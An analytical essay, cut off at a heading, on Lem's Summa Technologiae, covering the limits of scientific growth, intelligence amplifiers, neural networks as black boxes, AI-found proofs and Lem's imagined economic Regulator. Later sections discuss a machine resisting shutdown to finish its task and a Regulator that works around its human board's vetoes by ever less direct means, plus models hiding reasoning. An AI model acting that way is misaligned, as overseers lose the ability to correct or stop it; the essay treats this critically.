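Lem describes science as a communication channel between a civilisation and the world. A channel can carry only so much information per second, so carrying more requires parallel channels, and each new scientist is one. More scientists find out more, their findings raise new questions, and answering those questions requires more scientists. This positive feedback continues until there is nobody left to recruit. Lem calls that point the information barrier, or the "megabyte bomb".

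Scientists have always missed things that nobody suspected were there. Beyond the barrier, they would also have to neglect things they knew were worth studying. Lem compares scientists to a line of people advancing into open country. The line can widen without leaving larger gaps only while recruits keep joining.

Lem's feedback loop, however, gives a reason to doubt the "bomb". If scientists' work generates the new questions, the questions should multiply more slowly when the number of scientists levels off. Suppose each scientist answers one question a year and raises two. A fixed workforce of a million then adds a million unanswered questions every year, so the backlog grows at a constant rate rather than exponentially.

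Lem imagines a sceptic who objects that some phenomena have always gone unstudied and that good planning can keep the important fields supplied with experts. He replies that a civilisation must learn to use its next source of energy before the present one runs out. If coal and oil had run out around 1900, people would probably not have had nuclear power by the middle of the century, because developing it took enormous amounts of energy. Each change of fuel has also taken more energy than the last. So even if research only slows down, its results can come too late. But Lem estimates that existing knowledge could drive technology for another hundred years or so.

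Lem argues against planning on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance which research will succeed. He imagines a lottery with a million tickets, a thousand of them winners. A group that buys every ticket gets every prize, but a group that buys half "may" get none. In fact, a random half would almost certainly contain roughly 500 winners, and the chance that it contains none is about one in $2^{1000}$.

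The lottery analogy works better if the winning tickets come in bundles, because a government that cuts research usually drops whole fields, and one field may contain all the steps to a great discovery. If only three discoveries in a century really matter, and each has an independent 50% chance of being in the half of science that the government keeps, the government has a one-in-eight chance of missing all three.

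### Win, draw or defeat

Price thought that people should accept the end of exponential growth and not waste effort on palliatives for "an incurable process", but Lem looks for a cure. He describes a "Big Game" between Civilisation and Nature, which Civilisation can win, draw or lose. Nature has no aims or strategy, so the comparison is mainly a way to sort the possible outcomes.

Defeat means that a civilisation can't study everything and has to specialise. It gives up one field after another, and later generations find these choices harder and harder to reverse. The civilisation may have to restrict births or people's choice of profession. Lem recognises that giving up fields is difficult because the sciences depend on one another, so cutting physics harms medicine. He expects such a society to rise and fall for centuries, but doesn't think it must collapse.

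Individual scientists have specialised. Infostory quotes the sociologist Daniel Bell on an American register of scientific personnel that listed 54 specialisms soon after the Second World War and over 900 twenty years later. *As Science Evolves* traces this to a growing burden of knowledge, meaning that newcomers must learn more before they can add anything. Journals published 941,000 articles in 2006, and these cited more than four million earlier ones. One person can know only a fraction of them. This burden may help explain why output per scientist falls, but it isn't yet the defeat Lem described, because a civilisation of narrow specialists can still study everything if it has enough of them.

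In a draw, a civilisation shuts itself off from the flood of information by building "a world within a world", an artificial reality with its own feedback loops. It already has enough energy for millions of years. Nobody outside would notice it, and Lem elsewhere offers this as a reason why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. He defends the idea by arguing that no law of nature forbids it, but by the standard he applied to gold, he would also have to show that people would want to live there.

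A win requires channels of unlimited capacity. It may seem that an army of artificial scientists would provide them, but Lem regards this as more of the same, since their number can't grow for ever either. His own figures show how much time they would buy. If the need for researchers doubles every $T$ years, multiplying the workforce by $M$ postpones the shortage by

$$T \log_2 M$$

years. With $T = 10$, a thousand times as many researchers would buy a century and a million times as many would buy two. Lem is right that this only defers the crisis, though a century is a long time in which to find something better.

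Discoveries would also grow more slowly than the number of researchers. In Lem's figures, eight times as many scientists make twice as many discoveries, so discoveries grow as the cube root of the number of scientists. If the same relation held for machines, a thousand times as many researchers would make ten times as many discoveries.

### Information farming

Lem sees two ways science could fully overcome its shortage of scientists. One is the intelligence amplifier, a machine that would surpass human scientists. The other is information farming, which he develops in his seventh chapter and which would extract theories from nature without any brain, human or electronic.

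Lem starts from the observation that people can consciously handle only a few variables at once, although a skier's brain automatically controls a great many on the way down a slope. Mathematics helps conscious thought mainly by letting people take one secure step after another. A fertilised egg solves a far more complicated problem without using equations. Lem therefore takes heredity as his model but changes the rule of selection, so that what survives on the farm is whatever represents the environment most accurately, rather than the organism best adapted to it.

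Scientists would begin, as usual, by choosing a phenomenon and the variables that seem to matter. Chemists would then make several trillion large molecules, each changing over time in a way that might match the phenomenon. A device that Lem calls a sieve would observe the real phenomenon and encode its state in other molecules. Any of the original molecules that had correctly "predicted" the state would bind to the encoded ones, much as an antibody binds to its target, and go on to the next sieve.

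The molecules that survive many rounds are working models of a single phenomenon. The farm then breeds a new generation to imitate these models with fewer variables. Molecules that leave out something important soon make a wrong prediction and drop out, so the survivors leave out only irrelevant detail, and each amounts to a theory of the whole class of phenomena. Theories of different classes can compete in the same way to produce more general ones.

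Selection can be very fast, since forty sieves reduce a trillion wrong models to about one if each wrong model has an even chance of passing each sieve. But sieves can only select from models already in the population. If a model involves a hundred yes-or-no choices, there are about $10^{30}$ possible models, and a trillion molecules cover one in $10^{18}$ of them, so the farm would need a way to produce promising variants. Lem knows this, and contrasts his plan with Ashby's idea of filtering pure noise. He doesn't say how chemists would make molecules that start out nearly right, and compares himself to a teacher of dragon-fighting whose pupil could never find a dragon.

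Modern machine learning partly resembles Lem's farm. A neural network can learn to predict a complicated process from examples, without anyone first writing down a theory. But training corrects a network's errors, whereas Lem's sieves only discard failures. Lem also expected people to translate the finished theory into language they could understand, which is often very hard to do with a trained network. The farm would solve only the shortage of scientists. The sieve would still need observations of the world, so breeding a theory of a ten-year process could take decades unless good records already existed.

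### What happened to research productivity

The best-known test of whether discoveries are taking more research effort is an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. In several industries, research effort had risen substantially while productivity had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the paper's figure for the fall in productivity, 7 percent a year, and describes a similar pattern in agriculture, where the number of researchers rose while crop yields grew more slowly.

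Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years, as Warsh reports in *The great productivity stagnation*. Lem's similar figure of fifteen years is for discoveries per scientist, whereas Bloom and colleagues divide a percentage rate of growth by the number of researchers. In Lem's figures, discoveries grow at a steady 2.3 percent a year while the number of scientists doubles every ten years, so productivity in the economists' sense would halve every ten years. That is faster than their estimate for the whole country and about the same as their result for chips.

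Lem was therefore right about the direction and close on the speed. Falling productivity doesn't by itself stop progress, as *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out. Chips continued to improve because companies kept hiring more researchers. Lem would agree, since the crisis he predicted begins only when there is nobody left to hire.

Evidence from great discoveries is harder to interpret. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, finds that work from the 1980s does not stand out among Nobel prizes compared with work from the previous four decades, although scientists published many more papers in the 1980s. But the Nobel committees award only a few prizes each year, so the prizes can't show whether the total number of great discoveries has grown. For this sort of reason, Clancy also looks at the most-cited papers.

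No ceiling on the number of scientists has appeared. Price wrote in 1965 that growth in the leading scientific countries had been falling behind since about 1950 and would virtually break down after 30 to 45 years. He expected developing countries to keep the world total growing. Lem treats humanity as one pool of recruits and leaves out this possibility. Baker, Powell and colleagues conclude in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020* (2025) that Price's "scientific doomsday" has not come, and they put annual output at over three and a half million new articles. But this is a count of articles, and Lem had already complained of archives full of dissertations that led to nothing useful.

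Mabe thinks the number of researchers will eventually reach a limit, set by what an economy can afford. That limit would come long before everyone was a scientist. Lem's argument would be stronger if he had counted salaries and laboratories as well as people.

### Artificial researchers

Suppose Lem's army of artificial scientists consists of 10,000 AI agents, and they solve a famous mathematical problem in 100 hours. If an agent's hour is worth a person's, that is a million hours of work, or 500 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. No university could recruit 10,000 mathematicians for four days. Lem's limit on the number of researchers came from the size of the human population, whereas the number of agents depends on computers and electricity.

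A mathematical problem like this suits machines unusually well because it has advantages that much of science lacks. Mathematicians have already stated the question, so nobody has to guess which line of research to back. The agents don't have to wait for experiments, and a computer can check the proof.

Machines may also speed up a laboratory much less than their share of its work suggests. In a laboratory where AI writes most of the code, 90 percent of the changes might still need a person to steer or contribute. If those changes take as long as before and the other 10 percent take no time, the work goes only $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, times as fast. And if each advance takes more work than the last, as Lem's figures imply, the laboratory may need the machines' help just to maintain its old pace.

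## Lem on building a machine more intelligent than its builder

The intelligence amplifier, Lem's other full cure for the shortage of scientists, came from W. Ross Ashby, who had built the homeostat. Ashby set out the idea in a 1956 paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". Time's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a magazine report on the paper, explains the name by comparing the amplifier to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies its driver's muscle power. Ashby also had a unit for measuring problem-solving power.

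### Problem solving as selection

To solve a problem, in Ashby's view, is to select a right answer from a set of possible ones. A mechanic picks out the faulty part in an engine, and a chess player picks one move from the thirty or so that the rules allow. If there are $N$ possibilities and $M$ of them would do, the amount of selection in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{M}.$$

One bit halves the possibilities. Picking one option in a million therefore takes about 20 bits, since twenty halvings reduce a million to one.

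Time quotes Ashby's remark that any random sequence, if long enough, "will contain all the answers". A machine could therefore produce options at random and stop at the first one that passes a test. Its designer has to supply the test but doesn't need to know the answer.

A person who tests one option a second gets through 28,800 in an eight-hour day, which amounts to about 15 bits of selection. A machine that tests a million options a second, day and night, gets through 86 billion in a day, or about 36 bits. The designer may have put far less into the machine, for instance 10 bits to choose one of about a thousand possible designs. The rest comes from the tests, because each adds a little information about the problem. Similarly, a crane gets its power from a motor, and the driver only steers.

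Random search soon becomes hopeless, though, because each extra bit doubles the number of trials. For 100 bits, a machine making a trillion trials a second would need about 40 billion years. Lem puts the number of possibilities in chess at $10^{99}$, or 329 bits.

A machine needs far fewer trials if the test can mark parts of an answer separately. If a 100-bit answer consists of ten 10-bit parts and the test shows which parts are right, the machine needs at most 10,240 trials, because each part has 1,024 possibilities. Whether anyone can build a useful amplifier depends largely on finding such a test.

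### An intelligence quotient of 10,000

In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem measures an intelligence amplifier by IQ. He writes that an average person scores between 100 and 110, an extremely intelligent one 140 to 150, and hardly anybody more than 190. Industrial machines multiply a worker's strength about a hundredfold. An amplifier that did the same for intelligence would have an "intelligence quotient of 10,000", and Lem thinks such an amplifier is no less possible than a machine a hundred times as strong as a person.

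It makes sense to multiply strength because zero watts means no work at all. A fit person can sustain about 75 watts, and a 7,500-watt engine does a hundred times as much work in the same time. IQ has no such zero. Psychologists chose 100 as the average score, but they could have chosen 500, and Lem's hundredfold amplifier would then score 50,000. If they had chosen 0, the amplifier would leave an average person at 0.

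On the usual scale, a score of 10,000 lies

$$\frac{10{,}000 - 100}{15} = 660$$

standard deviations above the average. If scores follow the normal curve, fewer than one person in $10^{94{,}000}$ would reach it. Testers work out scores by comparing people with one another, so no test could ever award this one. The older definition of IQ, mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, is no better. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have the mind of an average person aged one thousand.

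Ashby's scale of bits does have a zero, but "a hundred times as intelligent" could still mean two very different things. It could mean that the machine makes a hundred times as many trials as a person, which adds only 6.6 bits, or that it achieves a hundred times as many bits as the person with 15 bits, which would let it pick one option out of about $10^{451}$.

Lem's comparison with muscle power supports only the looser claim that human ability is not a natural limit. Elsewhere in the chapter he argues this better. Evolution produced human intelligence by selecting on a fairly small number of traits, so humans are probably rather ordinary among intelligent beings, and there is no reason to think that evolution stopped at the highest possible level.

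### The designer's paradox

Lem sees a difficulty in asking someone to build a machine "cleverer than him". If the builder writes a program in advance, the program fixes the limits of the machine's intelligence. Lem compares the task to lifting oneself by the hair with a hundred-kilo weight attached to one's feet.

The paradox is weaker than it sounds, because people don't know everything that follows from what they write. A programmer can write a few lines that find the millionth prime number without knowing what it is. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a program that its engineers had largely written by hand, and none of those engineers could have beaten him. But a handwritten program does restrict a machine to methods that its author can state. This matters a great deal for tasks such as recognising a face, which people do easily but can't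 explain.

Lem proposes that the constructor stop writing the program and treat the amplifier as a black box, checking only whether its outputs are right. He imagines an engineer who won't jump over a ditch until he has measured the local force of gravity and the strength of his own muscles, and worked out what his cerebellum will do. A bolder colleague just jumps, and if he lands on the far side he has solved the problem. The jumper's brain has done the equivalent of a lot of mathematics, but he couldn't write any of it down. Other parts of his brain would have to translate the wordless language of nerve impulses into symbols. Lem wants an amplifier that turns inputs into solutions without this translation.

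The jumper is a good example of skill without theory, but he learned it by falling over for years as a child. He could also tell at once whether he had cleared a ditch. It is harder to say how people would check a machine that answers questions nobody else can answer. Sometimes the check is easy. If a computer spends months factoring a huge number, anyone can multiply the factors together in a moment to confirm the result. Nobody can check a plan for reducing unemployment that easily, at least not for years.

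Lem's other example is about what to build the box from. Experimenters had put powdered iron into an aquarium with a colony of ciliates, single-celled creatures that swim by beating tiny hairs. The ciliates swallowed some of the iron with their food, and a magnetic field outside the tank then influenced their movements. Lem treats the strength of the field as the input and the movements as the output. The experimenters had made a working system from parts they could never have diagrammed. He also mentions chemical solutions in which an electric current deposits substances that change how well the solution conducts. He admits that none of these trials had led to a breakthrough, and that many cyberneticists disliked the approach.

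Unlike Ashby's homeostat, the aquarium has no mechanism for comparing the ciliates' movements with a goal or altering the ciliates when they miss it. The example shows that people can build with parts they don't understand, as brewers had done for thousands of years, but it doesn't show how to make the result intelligent. Lem more or less concedes this when he writes that engineers will have to try every approach, from living cells to solid bodies.

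### Taube's attack and Lem's hopes for the perceptron

The American information scientist Mortimer Taube called thinking machines a myth in the subtitle of a 1961 book, which Lem quotes at length. Taube accuses computer scientists of failing to use the subjunctive. He says they treat a program as equivalent to a machine and a flow chart as equivalent to a program. They then state that somebody could write the flow chart, and go on to talk about the machine as if it existed. Taube also calls their reasoning circular. A designer sets out to imitate the brain, which nobody has described, declares that the resulting machine has features like the brain's, and then "discovers" that it behaves like a brain.

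Lem answers that part of the book is out of date. Taube had listed the perceptron among the nonexistent devices, but perceptrons existed, and so did programs that played chess at an average level. Lem sees no reason to wait until a machine has beaten the last world champion before admitting that chess machines exist, because most people, himself included, can't play even an average game. But he agrees with Taube that a person and a machine can reach the same result by different processes, and he warns readers not to draw conclusions about human psychology from the behaviour of programs.

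Lem disagrees with Taube, who thought machines could not imitate intuition. He cites experiments on chess players by a Russian researcher, Tikhomirov. Earlier researchers had asked players to think aloud, but players were unaware of most of their own searching, so Tikhomirov recorded their eye movements. Players' eyes searched a smaller part of the board when the opponent moved as expected and a larger part after a surprise. Just before a player had a sudden idea, the player's eyes made a series of very fast movements, though the player did not yet know an idea was coming. Lem concludes that inspiration only seems to come from nowhere. This makes intuition look like a process that an engineer could study, although eye movements show only where a player looks, not how the brain uses that information to form a plan.

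Taube's complaint about the subjunctive applies to Lem's own amplifier, which Lem describes only as something that somebody could build. His case for perceptrons is much stronger because he can say what they did. After training under "a relatively simple algorithm", they recognised digits and letters. They couldn't recognise faces or read a text, but Lem called them an important step towards machines that would read, which would spare operators from translating every task into machine language. He also hoped that later perceptrons would help people understand intuition. He didn't mind that they worked only "more or less", because evolution had produced approximate devices long before anything that used logic explicitly, so they were presumably easier to make.

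The perceptron is a better answer to the designer's paradox than the ciliates are. A programmer can write a short learning rule, understand it completely, and let the machine learn the rest from examples. Lem doesn't apply this idea to the amplifier, and earlier in the chapter he wrote that nobody can program a black box with an algorithm.

### Trained networks as black boxes

Modern neural networks descend from the perceptron, and they bear out Lem's main proposal. Engineers train a language model and judge it by its results, without writing down the rules by which it translates a letter or proves a theorem. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) describes how teaching the theory of computation has changed accordingly. Programmers used to know how a well-designed program worked, but with neural networks they can mostly only look at inputs and outputs.

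Lem was looking for his black box in chemistry and living cells, whereas these networks run on ordinary digital chips. He also missed the method that trains them, gradient descent. Let $w$ stand for all the adjustable weights of a network and $L(w)$ for its total error on a set of examples. Training repeats a small step many times:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight increased slightly, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Each weight therefore moves a little in the direction that reduces the error.

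This is like an extreme version of a test that marks each part of an answer separately. If an engineer tried out new weights at random, each trial would show only how well all of them worked together. To learn by trial which way to move each of a billion weights, the engineer would have to change them slightly, one at a time, and run the network a billion times. Backpropagation works backwards from the error through the layers and finds all billion directions with about as much computation as a few runs.

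Lem says very little about what the amplifier would learn from. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, so it starts with the results of selections people have made over centuries. In Ashby's terms, many of its bits come from those selections.

Lem expected perceptrons to become more complex, but he did not say how large they would have to be. Perceptrons in 1960 had at most a few thousand adjustable weights, while the largest networks now have trillions.

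These networks are also opaque in a different way from the ciliates. Engineers can read every weight and intermediate result and rerun the same calculation, but they can't easily say what all the numbers amount to. Researchers in the field called interpretability have tried to work this out. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely, by breaking it into components that make sense and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

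A change of priorities doesn't prove that a complete account is impossible, and Lindsey gives other reasons for the change. One is that models have already misbehaved in ways that somebody has to investigate now. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people who read only what a model writes may miss problems. This counts against Lem's view that nobody would need to know how a black box works. If a machine can give acceptable answers for bad reasons, its users can't judge it by results alone and need to know what goes on inside.

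Cammarata takes a more hopeful view of the research. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, the individual units of a network, even in models with trillions of weights. Many researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Their best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to the design of InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them did.

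Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is true of every network, knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to explain why together they produced a certain answer, just as a list of employees' duties doesn't explain a company's decisions.

### The gnostic machine

Lem thought that Ashby's amplifier would fall short of a scientist. Later in the chapter, in "Doubts and Antinomies", he writes that such a machine could choose among far more options than a person could. This helps in deciding which path to take, but a scientist must often guess that a path exists. Before 1900, for example, physicists weren't choosing between theories with and without quanta, because nobody had thought of quanta.

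In Ashby's terms, invention is also selection, but from a much larger set. A 2,000-character page written in a 30-character alphabet is one of $30^{2000}$ possible pages, so selecting it takes about 9,800 bits. The set includes a page that explains quanta, but blind search would never find it, so an inventor, like Lem's information farm, needs a source of promising candidates. That source could itself be the product of earlier selection. For example, training selects a network's weights, and good weights make good proposals more likely.

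Lem calls a machine that could create theories a "gnostic machine." He thinks it would be most useful for studying systems such as societies. Physicists can study atoms, nuclei and solid bodies as separate levels, but Lem argues that sociologists can't separate levels this way, because what happens to a society depends sometimes on individuals and sometimes on the mass of people. A theory of society would need an enormous number of variables, and the machine might produce it as a system of equations too large for anyone to hold in their head.

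He compares the reader of such a theory to someone reading the genetic text of a bacterium, which would divide hundreds of times before the reader had finished. The figure is about right. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has 4.6 million genetic letters, and reading them at five letters a second, without a break, would take nearly eleven days. Under good conditions the bacterium divides every twenty minutes, which is more than 700 times in that period.

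The machine could simplify its theory, but Lem fears that every simpler version would leave something out and still be too complicated. He recalls the tale of a sage who brings a king a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, each of which is too much for the king. In Anatole France's version, the sage finally reduces the history of mankind to one sentence, that people were born, suffered and died, which the king can understand but which wouldn't help him govern.

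Lem also considers the more comforting possibility that people might be like pupils who understand Euclid's geometry although they could never have invented it. He replies that the comparison fails because the pupils' teacher didn't invent geometry either. But somebody did invent it, and pupils can follow that person's reasoning too.

To rule out the comforting possibility, Lem must also assume that a very large theory has no short version that keeps what matters. Sometimes there is such a version. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but its pressure, volume and temperature describe it well enough for many purposes, because the differences between molecules average out. Lem's remark about single persons implies that the differences between people in a society don't always average out. He may be right about societies, but he offers no way to tell in advance which theories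 can be shortened. He returned to the idea in *Golem XIV*, in which a computer lectures to people who can follow only part of what it tells them.

### Machine proofs and human readers

The best evidence so far comes from mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with many consequences for prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). At one line a second, a person would need more than 4,800 hours to read it, or well over two years of full-time work. The proof looks very like the output of a gnostic machine, but its length doesn't show that the ideas behind it are too large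 to explain, because formal code spells out many small steps that a mathematician would skip.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results at once, and at first almost nobody could follow any of the proofs (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems so hard that even good approximate answers are out of reach. Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked towards a proof for years, could not read the paper without AI help. But when she asked a model what one component of the proof achieved, it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Unlike Lem's king, who could not question the sage, she could question the model. She had only just begun to read the proof, so it was too early to tell how much of it people would come to understand.

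People can trust a proof in Lean without understanding it, because the program that checks it is small enough for them to understand. This partly addresses another of Lem's worries. He suggests that machines might control one another, and asks what people should do when two of them disagree. A proof checker can settle the disagreement, and it can be far simpler than the machine that found the proof. But it works only where people agree on exactly what counts as correct, and no such program could check a theory of society.

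A result from the same November is more direct evidence against Lem. Suppose an engineer wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find it is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive, adding each one unless it would close a loop. But the engineer first has to sort the links by price, and for large networks, doubling the number of links more than doubles the sorting time.

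For decades, computer scientists looked for a way to find a network's minimum spanning tree without random choices, in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They had a method that was this fast but relied on random choices. The best method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it would never exceed 4 for any network anyone could build. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) removed that factor. In a passage quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the three researchers write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The ideas came from OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with very little intellectual help from people. The researchers carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

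The model found a path that people had missed, though Moshkovitz alone had spent about two years on the problem. By Lem's reasoning, each simpler version of the model's work should still have been too complicated, but the three researchers, like Euclid's pupils, ended up with one they could check and explain.

Their subject was easy in that anyone can state exactly what the algorithm has to do, whereas Lem was thinking of theories with a vast number of interacting variables. Researchers are also more likely to publish a machine's idea if they understand it, so cases that would support Lem may go unreported.

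AlphaFold comes closer to what Lem had in mind. It is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists widely use its predictions but have no short set of rules that would replace the network. AlphaFold would be an example of what Lem meant if they searched for such rules for years and every version a person could follow predicted much worse than the network.

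## Lem on machines that run an economy

Lem hoped that a gnostic machine would produce theories of society. In the same chapter of *Summa Technologiae*, he considers what would happen if people also let machines manage society, starting with the economy. He doesn't expect the machines to rebel. He treats the fear of rebellion as a medieval belief in demons that survived into the technological age, and writes that no intelligence amplifier "will turn into an Electronic Antichrist". Like Clarke, he thinks people who expect hostile machines are projecting human motives onto them.

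Lem allows that a very complicated machine might develop a personality, though one completely unlike a human's. That is a reason not to expect ambition or resentment from it. But a machine without feelings might still prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't finish its task if they did. Lem doesn't consider this when he dismisses the idea of a revolt. His own examples show other ways a machine could do great harm without ill will.

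### A steel mill that does its job too well

Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of business cybernetics whom Lem mistakes for an American, proposed a "homeostatic corporation" and worked out its theory for a large steel mill. The mill's "brain" would adjust to changes in the supply of workers, ore and coal, in the demand for steel, and in its own costs. Whenever something upset the balance, the brain would reorganise the mill until the balance returned, much as Ashby's homeostat changed its own connections.

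Some experts complained that Beer's model of a steel mill lacked "religion". Beer had based it on a living organism, and an organism's only standard of value is its survival. Biologists don't call a hungry predator wicked for eating other animals. Lem asks whether the mill may likewise "devour" its competitors. He also asks whether it should maximise production or profit, and what it should do if people stop needing steel. It might survive by becoming a plastics factory, but nothing in its design gives a reason to choose plastics.

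Beer answered that a board of owners would make the general decisions and the brain would carry them out. Lem replies that the brain would still make moral decisions, because it would dismiss workers or cut their pay whenever the best organisation of the mill required it. If it had to ask a manager each time, it would no longer regulate itself. Without that check, it might bankrupt all its competitors and bring down the national economy, not through a malfunction but by doing its owners' task too well.

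An obvious remedy is to put labour law into what Lem calls the machine's "axiomatic kernel", the rules it can't break. He thinks this would protect the workers but might make the machine more harmful to competitors, or to steel producers abroad. Lem gives no figures, but some invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose the mill can raise its income by the same amount in four ways:

| Method | Cost to the mill |
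|---|---|
| Cut wages | £1 million in strikes |
| Undercut a competitor until it closes | £2 million in discounts |
| Dump waste in a river | £3 million in fines |
| Build a better furnace | £4 million in materials and labour |

Without any rules, the machine cuts wages. If the law forbids that, it ruins the competitor, and if the law forbids both, it pollutes the river. It builds the furnace only when lawmakers have ruled out everything cheaper. Lem is right that a single rule may just move the harm elsewhere, but enough rules can leave the honest method as the cheapest. However, lawmakers have to think of the harmful methods beforehand, and a machine that searches widely may find some they missed.

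Lem points out that human managers also do harm they didn't foresee. But people can at least ask a manager what a decision will do to a town, which they can't do with Lem's black box. A modern language model can answer such a question, though its explanation may not match the calculation that produced the decision.

Beer's later work was milder than what Lem feared. From 1971 to 1973 he helped the Chilean government design Cybersyn, a network for managing nationalised factories. Factories sent in their figures by telex, and a computer looked for unusual changes. It alerted the factory's managers first, and higher officials heard of a problem only if the managers had not solved it within a set time. People made the decisions throughout. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out how well it worked in the long run.

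### The Economic Regulator and the two drugs

Rules for one mill may shift the harm onto other people, so a government might install a more powerful black box to oversee all the mills. Lem calls government by such a machine electrocracy. His Economic Regulator would make the machines below it obey labour law and treat competitors fairly, and it would try to end unemployment.

Lem thinks the Regulator might put the country through a series of terrible crises before it becomes any good, because it learns from its mistakes. Its instructions might also conflict. For example, it can't automate industry and reduce unemployment at the same time unless somebody pays to retrain the workers who lose their jobs. It will also always act on partial knowledge, however much it learns.

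Lem then supposes that the Regulator has achieved a stable economy. It forecasts that population growth will lower the standard of living, perhaps next year or in thirty years. It also receives information about an otherwise harmless chemical that leaves women able to conceive on only a few days a year. It could add the chemical to the drinking water, but the plan would work only in secret, because people who knew would drink from wells and rivers instead. Lem calls rule that depends on the ignorance of the ruled "cryptocracy."

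To prevent this, the designers program the Regulator to publish every change it plans, and they give a human advisory board a "safety brake" that can stop any plan. The board stops the water plan. But most plans are less clear-cut, and Lem thinks the board usually won't know whether to use the brake. If it uses the brake too often, the Regulator no longer regulates anything. The board may also serve particular interests. Lem compares it to the opponents who blocked President Kennedy's plans for public health care.

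When the board blocks one plan, the Regulator looks for another. It may encourage people to marry later, or reward small families. If births still don't fall enough, it tries a less direct method. Lem imagines a drug against tooth decay that causes a genetic mutation. The new gene doesn't affect fertility by itself, but it lowers fertility when combined with another new gene, caused by a drug that men take against baldness. The Regulator finds in its statistics that population growth falls as more people use the tooth drug, so it starts to promote the drug.

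The Regulator openly reports the correlation to the board, whose scientists test the drug on animals. Animals don't take anything for baldness, so the scientists conclude that the drug doesn't affect fertility. The Regulator follows a correlation and has no information about genes either, so neither the machine nor its supervisors know what they are doing to the population.

Again the numbers here are invented and not Lem's. Suppose that each gene spreads from 5 percent of people to 40 percent, and that having one gene makes a person neither more nor less likely to have the other. The share of people with both then rises from

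$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.40 \times 0.40 = 16\%.$$

Each gene has become eight times as common, but the combination has become sixty-four times as common. A doctor who tracked either gene alone would therefore greatly underestimate how fast the problem was growing.

Lem also warns that after a hundred years, a side effect of prosperity might be that every sixth child has a short tail. Or the population might have become less intelligent, since intelligent people are harder to regulate. Nobody would have thought to write a rule against tails. Lem considers this enough to reduce the idea of a supreme Regulator to absurdity, and he wrote comic versions of such machines in his stories of the Phools and the Perfect Adviser.

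### How capable the Regulator would have to be

A machine could probably detect the correlation in Lem's example. Suppose 5 percent of people carry the baldness gene, and people who carry both it and the tooth gene have no children. A group who all carry the tooth gene will then have 5 percent fewer children than average. A survey of a few thousand families in each group could detect a difference that size, and a national regulator would have records on millions.

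Telling this correlation from all the others would be much harder. If the Regulator compares a million habits and products with the birth rate, and accepts any link that chance would produce only one time in a thousand, it will accept about a thousand links that are due to chance alone. Other links will be real but useless. For example, people who can afford dental treatment may have smaller families because they are richer. If so, giving the drug to everybody else would not change the birth rate.

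The Regulator could find out by promoting the drug in some regions and not in others. But the effect on births would appear only when the children who inherit the gene reach adulthood. Each trial would take twenty-five years, so the Regulator could run only four in succession in a century. Lem's example therefore assumes an optimiser that is either implausibly capable or very lucky.

The same mechanism is much more plausible where results come quickly. A program that chooses headlines for a news site can try thousands a day and keep the ones readers click. If frightening headlines get more clicks, the program will frighten people, even though its designers never mentioned fear and it has no information about what readers feel.

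Lem's board also makes an avoidable mistake. It knows that the Regulator plans to spread the use of a dental drug because births fall where people take it. The scientists ask whether the drug causes infertility, find no evidence that it does, and stop there. They could have objected to the reason itself, since a recommendation based on birth statistics is plainly not meant to improve anyone's teeth. Publication gave the board enough to block the plan, even though nobody understood the genetics.

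The board might still lose in the long run. Suppose it correctly blocks nine out of ten harmful plans, and the Regulator produces a new one each time. The chance that the board blocks all of the first twenty is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%.$$

The plans that get through will also tend to be the ones whose harm is hardest to see. More research helps only up to a point. A country with 1,000 medicines in use has 499,500 possible pairs, and its scientists can't test every pair for effects on the next generation.

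Lem's Regulator treats a blocked plan only as a failure of that plan. A better design would also treat it as information about the goal. If people reject the chemical in the water because they don't want a machine to decide how many children they have, the Regulator should not try to lower the birth rate by any other means unless they agree to it.

### The Coordinators and their supervisors

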